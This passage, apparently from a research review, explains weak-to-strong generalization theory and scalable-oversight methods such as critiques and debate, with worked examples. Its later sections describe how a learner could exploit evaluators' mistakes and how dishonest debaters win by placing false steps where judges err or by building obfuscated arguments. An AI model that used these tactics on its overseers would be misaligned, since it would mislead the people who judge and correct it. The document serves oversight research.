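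Even when the score is used honestly, picking the highest of many results also tends to overstate how good the best method is. If 100 methods all had a true PGR of 0.5, and chance made their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest would be about 0.75 on average. For luck alone to raise the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 in this way, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.3. The PGR of 0.94 on maths also makes it unlikely that luck explains most of the rise, although the researchers allowed further tuning for that task.

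The score probably mattered more as a guide to which ideas were worth pursuing. The two researchers must also have measured their results to tune their methods, so access to a score alone does not explain why the agents did so much better. But the agents could not have known they were making progress without it. And no one could have known that the best method would help on the code task, and the second-best would do harm, without correct answers for that task.

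The study therefore shows that a learner can recover almost the whole gap without training on correct labels, but not that anyone could find or recognise the right method without correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report no run in which the agents worked without a score, so nobody can say exactly how much of the 0.97 depended on having one. EleutherAI similarly concluded from its own experiments that even if a model happens to generalise well, checking this takes something more reliable than unaided human supervision.

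Developers could instead search for a method on tasks with known answers and then apply it where they have none. A later study suggests that they should search on several tasks at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault and never saw the test questions. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults, but methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise. The learners had no weak teacher, and the researchers caution in the accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

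### Learners that have already read good answers

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their experiments may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. One is that the learners had already read a lot of text by people who were good at the tasks. For instance, the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher, well above average. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct answers, so their teachers may have only needed to indicate which of their existing abilities to use.

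A superhuman model might instead have learned by trial and error to do things that nobody has ever written down, and such abilities could be harder to bring out. A forum post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that if the method works by steering a learner towards good behaviour it has already seen, its limit should be roughly the best behaviour in the training data, which in many fields is the best human performance.

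One experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests the opposite. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to teach a model that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The learner became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, even though its only labels came from AlexNet. However, the task was object recognition, which people still do well.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task on which the model was much better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the annotators had to say which was by the man. The five annotators were right 60% of the time on the test, while the model reached 80% when it had correct examples in its prompt. The 48 examples labelled by the annotators did not bring out this ability, but only 53.8% of those labels were correct. If the mistakes were random, the earlier capacity formula shows that the whole set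 carried at most about 0.2 bits of information, too little to indicate reliably even which label means "man".

The model also reached 80% without any human labels, using a method called internal coherence maximization. This method searches for a set of labels that follows simple rules of logic and in which the model can predict each label from the others. For example, texts A and B cannot each be more likely than the other to have been written by a man. The result suggests that training can bring out abilities in a model that exceed its teachers', even when the teachers' own labels fail to do so.

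### Human mistakes may be easier to copy

The other difference Burns and colleagues name is the kind of mistake the teacher makes. Their learners had not trained to predict the errors of small language models, and the larger learners seemed to have difficulty copying those errors. Human errors are common in the text language models learn from, so a learner with human teachers might find it easier to predict what a person would say than what is true, and training on their labels would reward it for doing so. Burns and colleagues accept that this may have made their results look better than they would be with people, and suggest a test in which eight- or nine-year-olds teach the strongest models.

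In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a related danger in methods that use no weak teacher, only correct labels on much easier tasks or no labels. These methods work if truth is the most prominent distinction the model makes between statements, but another distinction could be more prominent.

In one test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and accuracy fell when the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In another, the model had to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable across the tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

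Canavan and colleagues tested CCS among other methods, and it is also the first step of the agents' method that had a PGR of 0.93. The agents' method uses the teacher's labels to decide which end of the signal means "better", but this does not help if the signal tracks something other than quality. If people consistently preferred neat code to working code, their labels could agree quite well with a signal for neatness. The rule about swapping the answers would not expose the mistake either, because a learner can prefer the neater program in either order.

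### Teaching values

Most of these experiments measure whether the learner gets the facts right. The reward modelling task is closer to values, but its "correct" answers were verdicts from human evaluators. A PGR of 1 would mean that the learner predicted those verdicts, including any mistakes the evaluators shared, as well as a model trained directly on the verdicts. The learner would then have surpassed the small language model that taught it, but not the human evaluators.

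A learner may also acquire its teacher's values without improving at the task. In *Imprinting* (2026), learners trained on scores from a teacher that tended either to avoid harm or to accept it. When the learners reasoned before answering, those with the harm-avoiding teacher avoided harm more than those with the harm-accepting teacher in all six comparisons. Most of the difference arose because learners with the harm-accepting teacher generally avoided harm less than those with an ordinary teacher. One of the two models tested became less accurate on held-out exam questions in all nine of its runs.

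Models already know a good deal about widely shared values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) used internal coherence maximization to train a reward model on moral judgements without human labels. The reward model was 71.3% to 75.4% accurate, close to one trained on human labels. The same method fails when a value is peculiar to one person. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When asked only which of two poems was better, the model matched this reader's preference no more often than chance, because it could not infer that preference from its knowledge of poetry.

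## Why a learner can surpass its teacher, and by how much

A learner can surpass its teacher only if it matches the teacher's correct labels more closely than the mistaken ones, even though nobody tells it which are which. Burns and colleagues observed this in language models. Theorists have since proved that it must happen in certain much simpler learners, and some have calculated how large the improvement can be.

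### Learners that cannot represent the mistakes

Suppose a learner has to predict how a program's running time changes with the size of its input. It can represent only proportional rules, such as "2 seconds more for every extra thousand records". The true changes are −2, 0 and 2 seconds for inputs that are a thousand records smaller than usual, the usual size, and a thousand records larger. The teacher labels them −2, 3 and 4. No proportional rule fits these labels exactly. The closest is 3 seconds per thousand records, which predicts −3, 0 and 3.

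The teacher's squared errors add up to 13 and the learner's to only 2. The squared differences between the learner's predictions and the teacher's labels add up to 11, which is exactly the improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit and prove that

$$L_{\text{learner}}\ \le\ L_{\text{teacher}}-\text{misfit}$$

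where each term is an average squared difference. The proof treats predictors as points in space. Training moves the learner to the point nearest the teacher among those it can represent. Suppose that this set of points contains the truth and is convex, which means that it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. The lines from the learner to the teacher and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90°, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The set is convex if, for example, developers train only the last layer of a network.

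If the learner can only approximate the truth, or sees a limited number of labels, the inequality holds with extra error terms. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy.

Developers can measure the misfit without any correct answers, but it may not show how much the learner has improved on its teacher. A learner that cannot represent the truth will disagree even with a perfect teacher, and all of that disagreement will be the learner's own error. The theorem also does not guarantee any improvement if the learner can match the teacher exactly, because the misfit is then zero. A large language model can probably represent a preference for neat code as easily as a preference for working code, so limited capacity would not stop it from copying evaluators who prefer neatness.

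### Too few labels to copy the mistakes

A learner may also have too little data to copy its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a learner that are the same kind of linear model, trained to completion by the same rule. When the learner has fewer labels than adjustable parameters, many parameter settings fit the labels perfectly, and the rule selects the setting with the smallest values. The learner therefore picks up only part of what the teacher learned.

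Whether the learner absorbs more of the truth or more of the error depends on the number of labels. With too few, it misses the pattern, and with too many, it picks up the teacher's noise. The learner can beat its teacher within a single range of label counts, at every count below the number of parameters, or within two separate ranges, depending on how noisy the teacher's training data was and how quickly the variation in the data falls off from one direction to the next.

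If the learner has more features than the teacher, how much of the teacher's error it filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large study of language models in which the learner's advantage shrank once the number of teacher labels passed a certain point. These results suggest that extra labels from a flawed teacher can make a learner worse, whereas extra verdicts from the misinformed evaluator in the first section were merely useless.

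### Stopping before the learner copies the mistakes

A learner with enough capacity and data to copy all of its teacher's mistakes can still avoid many of them if training stops early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that in one setting, given plenty of data, there is a point in training when the learner gives the right answer for every training example. It does so even though it has seen only the teacher's labels, some of which are wrong.

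Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, explain how early stopping works in two-layer networks. Each unit in the bottom layer computes a fixed random function of the input, and training adjusts only how the top layer weighs the units' outputs. The teacher is a small network trained as well as possible on correct answers, so its errors come only from having too few units. The learner is a much larger network of the same kind that starts with its top-layer weights at zero and trains on the teacher's answers. Neither network is pre-trained.

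A network's predictions are a sum of patterns, some more prominent in its features than others. Training picks up prominent patterns faster. After time t, the learner has acquired a share

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

of the weight that the teacher gives to a pattern, where λ is the pattern's prominence.

Suppose the truth consists of one prominent pattern, with λ = 1 and a weight of 1. The teacher gives it a weight of 0.9 and adds a faint, irrelevant pattern, with λ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.3. If the patterns are independent and of equal size, the teacher's squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. At t = 1 the learner has learned too little of the real pattern, and its error is 0.19. At t = 5 it has 99% of the teacher's weight on the real pattern but only 5% of the weight on the irrelevant one, and its error is 0.011. By t = 500 it has copied nearly all of both weights, and its error has risen to 0.099.

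Stopping training early helps the learner surpass its teacher because the truth lies in patterns that are prominent in the learner's features, while much of the teacher's error lies in faint ones. If the error lay in the more prominent patterns, a learner stopped early would pick up the error and miss the truth.

### The quadratic limit

Even with perfect timing, the learner in this example could not have eliminated its error. Filtering out the irrelevant pattern leaves the real one with a weight of 0.9, and the learner cannot tell from the teacher's answers that the weight should be 1. The remaining error is 0.1² = 0.01, the square of the teacher's error.

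Medvedev and colleagues prove that a limit of this kind holds very generally. Their theorem uses squared error, on a scale where the truth has a mean square of at most 1. If it is exactly 1, always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Both the teacher and the learner must be shrinkage-optimal, which means that scaling their predictions down towards zero would not bring them closer to what they trained on. In symbols, a predictor f trained to match g is shrinkage-optimal if

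$$\mathbb{E}\,(f(x)-g(x))^2\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,(\alpha f(x)-g(x))^2\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

For the teacher, g is the truth. For the learner, g is the teacher. The theorem then states that

$$L_{\text{learner}}\ \ge\ \frac{\left(\sqrt{1+3L_{\text{teacher}}}-\sqrt{1-L_{\text{teacher}}}\right)^2}{4}\ \ge\ \frac{3}{4}\,L_{\text{teacher}}^2$$

The exact minimum is somewhat lower than the square of the teacher's error because a shrinkage-optimal learner may give the real pattern slightly more weight than the teacher did.

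| Teacher's error | Its square | Minimum for one learner | Minimum for a chain of learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

An accurate teacher can therefore produce a far more accurate learner, but a teacher only slightly better than nothing cannot produce a good one. In a chain, each learner trains on the previous one's answers, as in the bootstrapping experiments of Burns and colleagues. The minimum error, or error floor, is lower for a chain than for a single learner. If the teacher's error is L, the chain's floor is (1 − √(1 − L))², which reaches zero only if L does.

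The PGR can hide this limit. If a model trained on correct answers would make no errors, and a learner's error is the square of its teacher's, the learner's PGR is 0.99 when the teacher's error is 0.01 but only 0.1 when it is 0.9.

The theorem covers any set of features, including those from pre-training, and any stopping time, as long as the learner trains only a top layer that starts at zero. It does not cover a learner whose top layer has already had some training. Such a learner may be better than its teacher before it is trained on any labels, so its error can be arbitrarily small regardless of the teacher's error. Medvedev and colleagues compare this learner to a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce colleagues' Chinese names from someone who speaks no Chinese. Fine-tuning a language model usually starts from its pre-trained parameters, so the quadratic limit does not generally apply.

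The same paper proves that in networks with linear units, the learner's error can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's. For ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, it proves a reduction only to about the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49, and even that depends on a standard assumption about random features. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, later showed under a similar assumption that the ReLU learner also achieves a quadratic improvement if the true pattern has a single degree of complexity, such as purely linear or purely quadratic. Their simulations closely match the formulas.

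The improvement can be smaller if the truth mixes patterns of different degrees. With 100-dimensional inputs, a ReLU network takes about 100 times as long to learn a quadratic pattern as a linear one. The learner misses the quadratic part if training stops early, but longer training gives it more time to copy the teacher's errors. Oliveira and Paquette give a formula for a good stopping time, but it depends on the teacher's error and the degree of the true pattern, and someone supervising unfamiliar work would not know either.

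### Good classifiers from almost random labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) reaches an apparently contradictory result. In its model, a teacher whose yes-or-no answers are barely better than coin flips can produce a learner that is almost always right. Both are linear classifiers. The teacher trains on a small number of correct labels, then labels a much larger set of examples for the learner. As the problems grow, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50% and the learner's approaches 100%, provided that the number of teacher labels grows fast enough. If it grows too slowly, the learner's accuracy also approaches 50%.

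The learner fits every label it receives, including the wrong ones, and could represent the teacher's rule exactly. It still classifies new examples well because it spreads the errors over very many weak features, where they have little effect on any one prediction. This is called benign overfitting. The true pattern is more prominent in the learner's features than in the teacher's, so the slight signal in each label adds up. If their features were equally good, the learner would gain nothing.

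The learner's accuracy on new examples is

$$\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{S}{N}$$

where S is the strength of the true signal in its predictions and N is the strength of the noise. It is 75% when they are equal and about 97% when the signal is ten times as strong. Halving both leaves the accuracy unchanged, whereas squared error depends on their absolute size.

This difference makes the two results compatible. Suppose a teacher gives the true pattern a weight of 0.05 and adds noise with a weight of 0.218. Its squared error is 0.95, close to the error of always predicting zero, and its answers have the right sign 57% of the time. A learner that keeps the 0.05 weight and removes all the noise still has a squared error of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, as the quadratic limit suggests. But 0.05 times the truth always has the right sign, so the learner makes no classification errors.

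The training methods also differ. Wu and Sahai's learner exactly fits a finite set of yes-or-no labels. Such a learner need not be shrinkage-optimal over all inputs, so the quadratic limit may not apply to it.

Which measure matters depends on how developers use the learner. A reward model whose scores were all a twentieth of their proper size would still rank all outputs correctly, and developers could multiply the scores by 20. A small squared error matters more when developers need the predicted value itself, such as the probability that a program will fail.

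The near-perfect accuracy also depends on favourable conditions. Wu and Sahai assume that the true pattern lines up exactly with one of the most prominent directions in the learner's features, and they expect real learners to improve less sharply. They also expect the learner to start imitating the teacher if there are enough labels and the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that is moderately prominent in the learner's features. Human errors could easily form such a pattern, because language models already represent them well.

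### Prior knowledge

A learner that starts with relevant knowledge may need its teacher only to indicate what the task is. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a task where the answer depends on a single direction in the data, but with no linear or quadratic trend. If the number of labels is only proportional to the number of dimensions, a learner that starts in a random direction fails to find the right one, even when the labels are correct. Pre-training on unlabelled data can bring the learner close to the right direction if that direction stands out in the data.

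From there, even flawed labels pull the learner towards the truth. If w is the learner's direction and v\* the true one, the pull is at least

$$\mu\,\lVert w-v^*\rVert^2-\phi\,\lVert w-v^*\rVert$$

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull and φ limits how far the teacher's mistakes can distort that pull. The expression is positive only while the distance is greater than φ/μ, so the guaranteed improvement stops there. The proof covers starting points within 0.6° to 6.1° of the truth, depending on the type of network, but in simulations the learner could start as far as about 50° away.

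Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different stages of pre-training. Early versions failed to surpass their teachers, and the ability emerged fairly abruptly later in pre-training. It tended to be stronger in versions that represented concepts as straight directions in their internal activity. Medvedev and colleagues proved that random networks can surpass a teacher without pre-training, but only on patterns that fixed random features can capture.

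Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse how this kind of elicitation might work in a reward model. They write the true reward as a sum over K tasks:

$$r^*(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\theta_k\cdot x)$$

Each task depends on one direction θ in a space of d dimensions. Pre-training has revealed only a much smaller subspace of s dimensions that contains θ. For example, it might have identified which of a reward model's features concern the safety of code, but not which combination of them the developers care about. Each task's teacher is a small network trained on that task alone.

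The learner generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace, the teacher scores them, and the learner trains on a transformed version of the scores. Awano and Suzuki prove that the learner finds the task's direction in roughly s^1.5 steps, where s is the size of the subspace, and that this number hardly depends on d. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the relevant parts of the learner aligned closely with the right direction within 10,000 steps. The learner also retained what it knew about a second, related task.

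Ordinary fine-tuning on correct scores did much worse in the same simulation. After 20 million steps it had not finished learning the task, and the parts of the network that handled the second task had drifted towards the first. But the two learners also differed in their inputs, as well as in their teachers. Ordinary fine-tuning drew inputs from the whole space, while the other learner queried inputs already known to be relevant. Much of the advantage may therefore come from better queries, and Awano and Suzuki acknowledge that other training methods could probably prevent the forgetting.

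The learner in this theorem also surpasses its teacher only in a limited sense. It learns the teacher's task and keeps abilities the teacher never had, but the theorem does not show that it becomes more accurate than the teacher at that task. The theorem guarantees alignment only to within the largest of three errors: the error in the teacher's scores, the error in the teacher's own direction, and the share of inputs that fall outside the relevant subspace. If the teacher's idea of safe code is slightly wrong, the learner's idea may be wrong to a similar degree. The analysis covers only the first layer of the network, so it is unknown whether the final reward scores would stay accurate for the other tasks.

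### Many teachers with different errors

A learner with many teachers can surpass all of them if the teachers make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained 50-million-parameter language models to predict the next move in records of human games. Each model's training data included only games by players rated up to a set level, with no information about ratings or the rules. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

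The models surpassed their teachers only when they played at a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Low temperature in effect takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that if all the teachers respond to the same inputs equally often, a learner that only reproduces their average behaviour cannot beat the best of them.

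Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, presumably those where individual players were likely to blunder. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Their moves varied less, which may have left fewer individual mistakes for the vote to remove. Zhang and colleagues stress that their models removed errors but did not find solutions beyond what human experts could have devised.

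Voting fails when the teachers share a misconception, but a learner can still surpass them if each teacher speaks mainly about what they know. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, compared these cases using invented facts about fictional people and places, so the facts could not have appeared in the models' pre-training data. When the simulated experts made independent mistakes, a model trained on data from 100 experts answered over 80% of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20% of the facts. The wrong answers were spread across many alternatives, so the right answer was usually the most common.

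In another test, each expert specialised in certain topics and wrote about them more often. Models came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the learner can surpass both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r is how well an expert answers question x and g is the probability that an answer to x in the training data comes from that expert. In other words, whoever knows more about a question has to answer it more often. People writing online may do this of their own accord, but evaluators usually judge whatever pairs developers send them. Sending each pair to a suitable specialist, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman did in simulation, would help to meet the condition.

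The hardest test required knowledge that no single expert had. For example, the model might have to name the birthplace of a book's author when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew where that author was born. The model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose to over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step, because it could then recall one expert's fact at a time.

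All these methods assume that differences between teachers are errors. When psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot should say that it is not a professional, low-temperature sampling gives the most common view, whether or not it is right, and hides the others.

### Learners that reason, investigate or act strategically

In most of these theorems, the learner only fits labels, but some learners can also search for better answers. Medvedev and colleagues mention a player who looks more moves ahead than the teacher did, and a learner that improves its own judgement by playing against itself. They note that Arthur Samuel's draughts program, described in 1959, already outperformed its human teacher. Similarly, a language model that runs its own code gets evidence that its evaluator may never have had. The quadratic limit does not apply to a learner with such evidence, because its answers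 no longer depend only on the teacher's.

A learner that models its evaluators could do worse than these theorems suggest. Early stopping and benign overfitting help when the teacher's mistakes look like faint or scattered patterns to the learner. If the learner can already accurately predict what evaluators will approve, the evaluators' mistakes form a single, prominent pattern, which the learner may pick up as quickly as the truth. The o3 results of Højmark and colleagues also suggest that greater capability alone may not make a learner less likely to copy its evaluators' mistakes.

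## Helping evaluators judge work beyond their own ability

If a learner can exploit its evaluators' mistakes, developers have a reason to reduce those mistakes. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge work they could not judge reliably unaided. Most of these methods rely on an answer being easier to check than to produce. Few people could find the prime factors of 1,022,117 by hand, but anyone can multiply 1,009 by 1,013 to check the answer.

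This does not hold for every kind of work. One input that crashes a program proves that the program can crash, but an evaluator who wants to be sure that it never crashes may have to consider every possible input, much as the teacher in the bug example had to check all 100 lines to show that none had a bug. Other work has no quick test. The only way to find out whether a research proposal is good may be to spend a year doing the research. An evaluator may also have to redo the work to check it, as *Competence, Not Accuracy* assumes AI judges do, and then checking takes as much skill as producing.

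### Three ways to help with the same program

Suppose the learner's subscription program has grown into a billing system of 5,000 lines, and an evaluator has an hour to decide whether it charges every customer correctly. One function crashes when a subscription that began on 29 February comes up for renewal, because it tries to use the same date in the next year, which does not exist. The evaluator would probably miss this bug while reading through all the code.

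Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones. An AI assistant might ask separately whether the system reads dates, calculates prices and renews subscriptions correctly, then split each question further until every one concerns a single function of about 20 lines. The evaluator is much more likely to notice that a 20-line renewal function ignores leap years. The small answers then combine into larger ones. For example, renewals work only if every renewal function does. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed training a model on answers assembled this way, then using the improved model as the assistant for harder questions.

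Dividing the 5,000 lines this way produces 250 such questions, so the evaluator has to leave most of them to colleagues or AI models. Even if each answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 250 are right is only 8%. A fault may also lie in how the parts work together, for instance if one function gives a subscription's length in days and the next takes it to be in months.

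An AI-written critique can help an evaluator by pointing to a specific fault. For example, another model, the critic, might read the whole system and report that renewal crashes for a subscription that began on 29 February 2028. The evaluator can then confirm the crash by running that one case. But a critic's failure to find faults is weak evidence that there are none, and when its objections are harder to test than a crash, it can mislead the evaluator by reporting faults that don't exist.

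Debate lets the learner answer the critic. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about code that would go roughly like this for the billing system. The critic points out the crash. The learner replies that the system's date library moves the anniversary to 28 February, and cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the documentation is for version 3 of the library, while the company's server runs version 2. Now the evaluator only has to check which version the server runs. The model that is right about the version wins the reward, and the other loses the same amount.

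Without help, this evaluator would have given a working system and a faulty one the same verdict. A critique or debate can help the evaluator tell them apart, so a model can learn targets from the feedback that it couldn't learn before.

### How far debate could extend a judge's reach

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate with an argument from complexity theory, which classifies questions by the time and memory needed to answer them. The judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single adviser supplies evidence, the judge can settle the questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. Two optimal debaters let the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial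 amount of memory, however long it runs.

The reason is that two debaters can narrow a dispute about a very long calculation to a single step. A computer with 300 bits of memory can be in 2³⁰⁰ different states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so it might run for nearly that many steps before giving an answer. Debater A says that the answer is yes, and debater B disagrees. The debate then goes as follows:

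1. A states what the memory contains halfway through the calculation.
2. B picks the half that it thinks contains an error.
3. A states what the memory contains halfway through that half, and B picks again.
4. After about 300 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks whether it follows the computer's rules.

If A's answer is false, at least one half always contains an error, and an optimal B always picks that half. If A is truthful, both halves are always correct, so B has no error to find. The judge reads a few hundred short messages about a calculation too long for anyone to read in full.

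The argument makes the strong assumption that the debaters are optimal. To state the midpoint truthfully, A has to know what the memory contains after about 2²⁹⁹ steps, which no real computer could work out. The argument also assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns the correct answer.

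Real evaluators also make mistakes on small questions, and a debater can look for them. Suppose evaluators are wrong about only one small question in 1,000, but always the same one. A random check would almost never find it, but a dishonest debater who knows which question it is, and who chooses how to divide the argument, may be able to place the false step there. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Voudouris and colleagues, which shows that systematic errors by judges can let dishonest debaters win and suggests varied juries as a partial remedy. Debate can therefore lower the error floor that evaluators' consistent mistakes create, but it removes the floor only if people judge the final questions correctly.

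### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

When debaters have limited ability, a dishonest one can win by building an argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a dishonest debater can win with an argument that both debaters know is wrong. A quick test shows that the product of two huge primes is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that such a number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that this is false for at least one range but doesn't know which. Whichever range the opponent picks, the debater divides it into ten again. After six rounds, an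 opponent who picks at random has about one chance in a million of having followed a particular factor all the way, so the dishonest debater nearly always wins.

The learner could do the same with its billing system by writing code that fails in a way neither model can identify, then defending each function separately.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. For the billing system, the debater would have to document why every piece of the code works. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the whole argument.

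In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The two models repeat this with the chosen subclaim, and a human judges the last one. If the estimate was p and the prover called it too low, the prover receives

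$$z-p$$

where z is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If the prover called the estimate too high, it receives p − z. Before the last round, the estimator's own estimates for the next level take the place of the truth, so the prover is rewarded for catching inconsistencies. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each range a 90% chance of containing none. If the prover picks a range and challenges its estimate as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can also report that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and so reject the conclusion without finding the flaw.

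An estimator that assigns low probabilities to every claim loses to an honest prover. If it gives a true subclaim a 10% chance, the prover challenges this as too low and gains 0.9 when the human confirms the subclaim. The rewards grow from round to round, so a win in a late round makes up for the prover's earlier losses.

An honest prover can still lose if its conclusion depends too delicately on the subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called ρ-stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then

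$$P(\text{conclusion changes})\ \le\ \rho\,\epsilon$$

Suppose a conclusion depends on nine subclaims all being true, and all nine are. A dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion by claiming that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each estimate is then only 1/9 too low, so the prover gains little by challenging any of them. Here ρ is 9. Now suppose the conclusion is that most of nine studies found a drug effective, and six did. To reject this conclusion, the estimator has to claim that at least two of the six positive results are wrong, which makes its estimates for those six too low by at least 1/3 on average. Here ρ is 3, and the estimator's error is easier to punish.

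The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. In the older protocol, an opponent who cannot find the flaw picks at random among q subclaims, so the number of debates grows as qᵈ. For the nine studies and three levels, these numbers are 27 and 729, apart from constant factors. But the computation the estimator needs grows as 2³ᵠ. Each extra subclaim multiplies this factor by eight, so each level can have only a few subclaims.

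Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to guarantee that a truthful prover can win. If an argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still gains nothing on average, but a truthful one may lose too. So there may be questions that both models can answer but the judge can never reward correctly. Mathematical proofs are likely examples, since one wrong step ruins them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having computers check those instead. The original paper's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 version corrects this. The corrected theorem is about average payoffs and still treats the human's answers as the truth.

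### Critiques and debates with human judges

In an early test of critiques, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries. Evaluators who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who did not. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but they also seemed to detect flaws that they did not describe.

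In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used RLHF to train a code critic. Evaluators preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time when the code contained mistakes a model had made naturally. The critic also caught more bugs than the reviewers, but it invented some. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. This is a good result for assisted evaluators, though it covers only bugs that somebody eventually recognised.

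The best early results for debate came from experiments in which the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had human debaters argue over questions about a long story that the human judges had not read. The debaters could show the judges short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers.

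These judges lacked access to the story rather than skill, and could probably have answered many of the questions themselves after reading it. A quotation from the story is also strong evidence that is easy to follow. Debate's advantage is less clear when judges already have all the information the debaters have. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat AI judges who answered directly under those conditions. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

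Two more recent trials tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after a debate between two AI models and fell by 1.3% after consultancy. Debate also moved people's confidence towards the truth and caused fewer people to abandon a correct belief.

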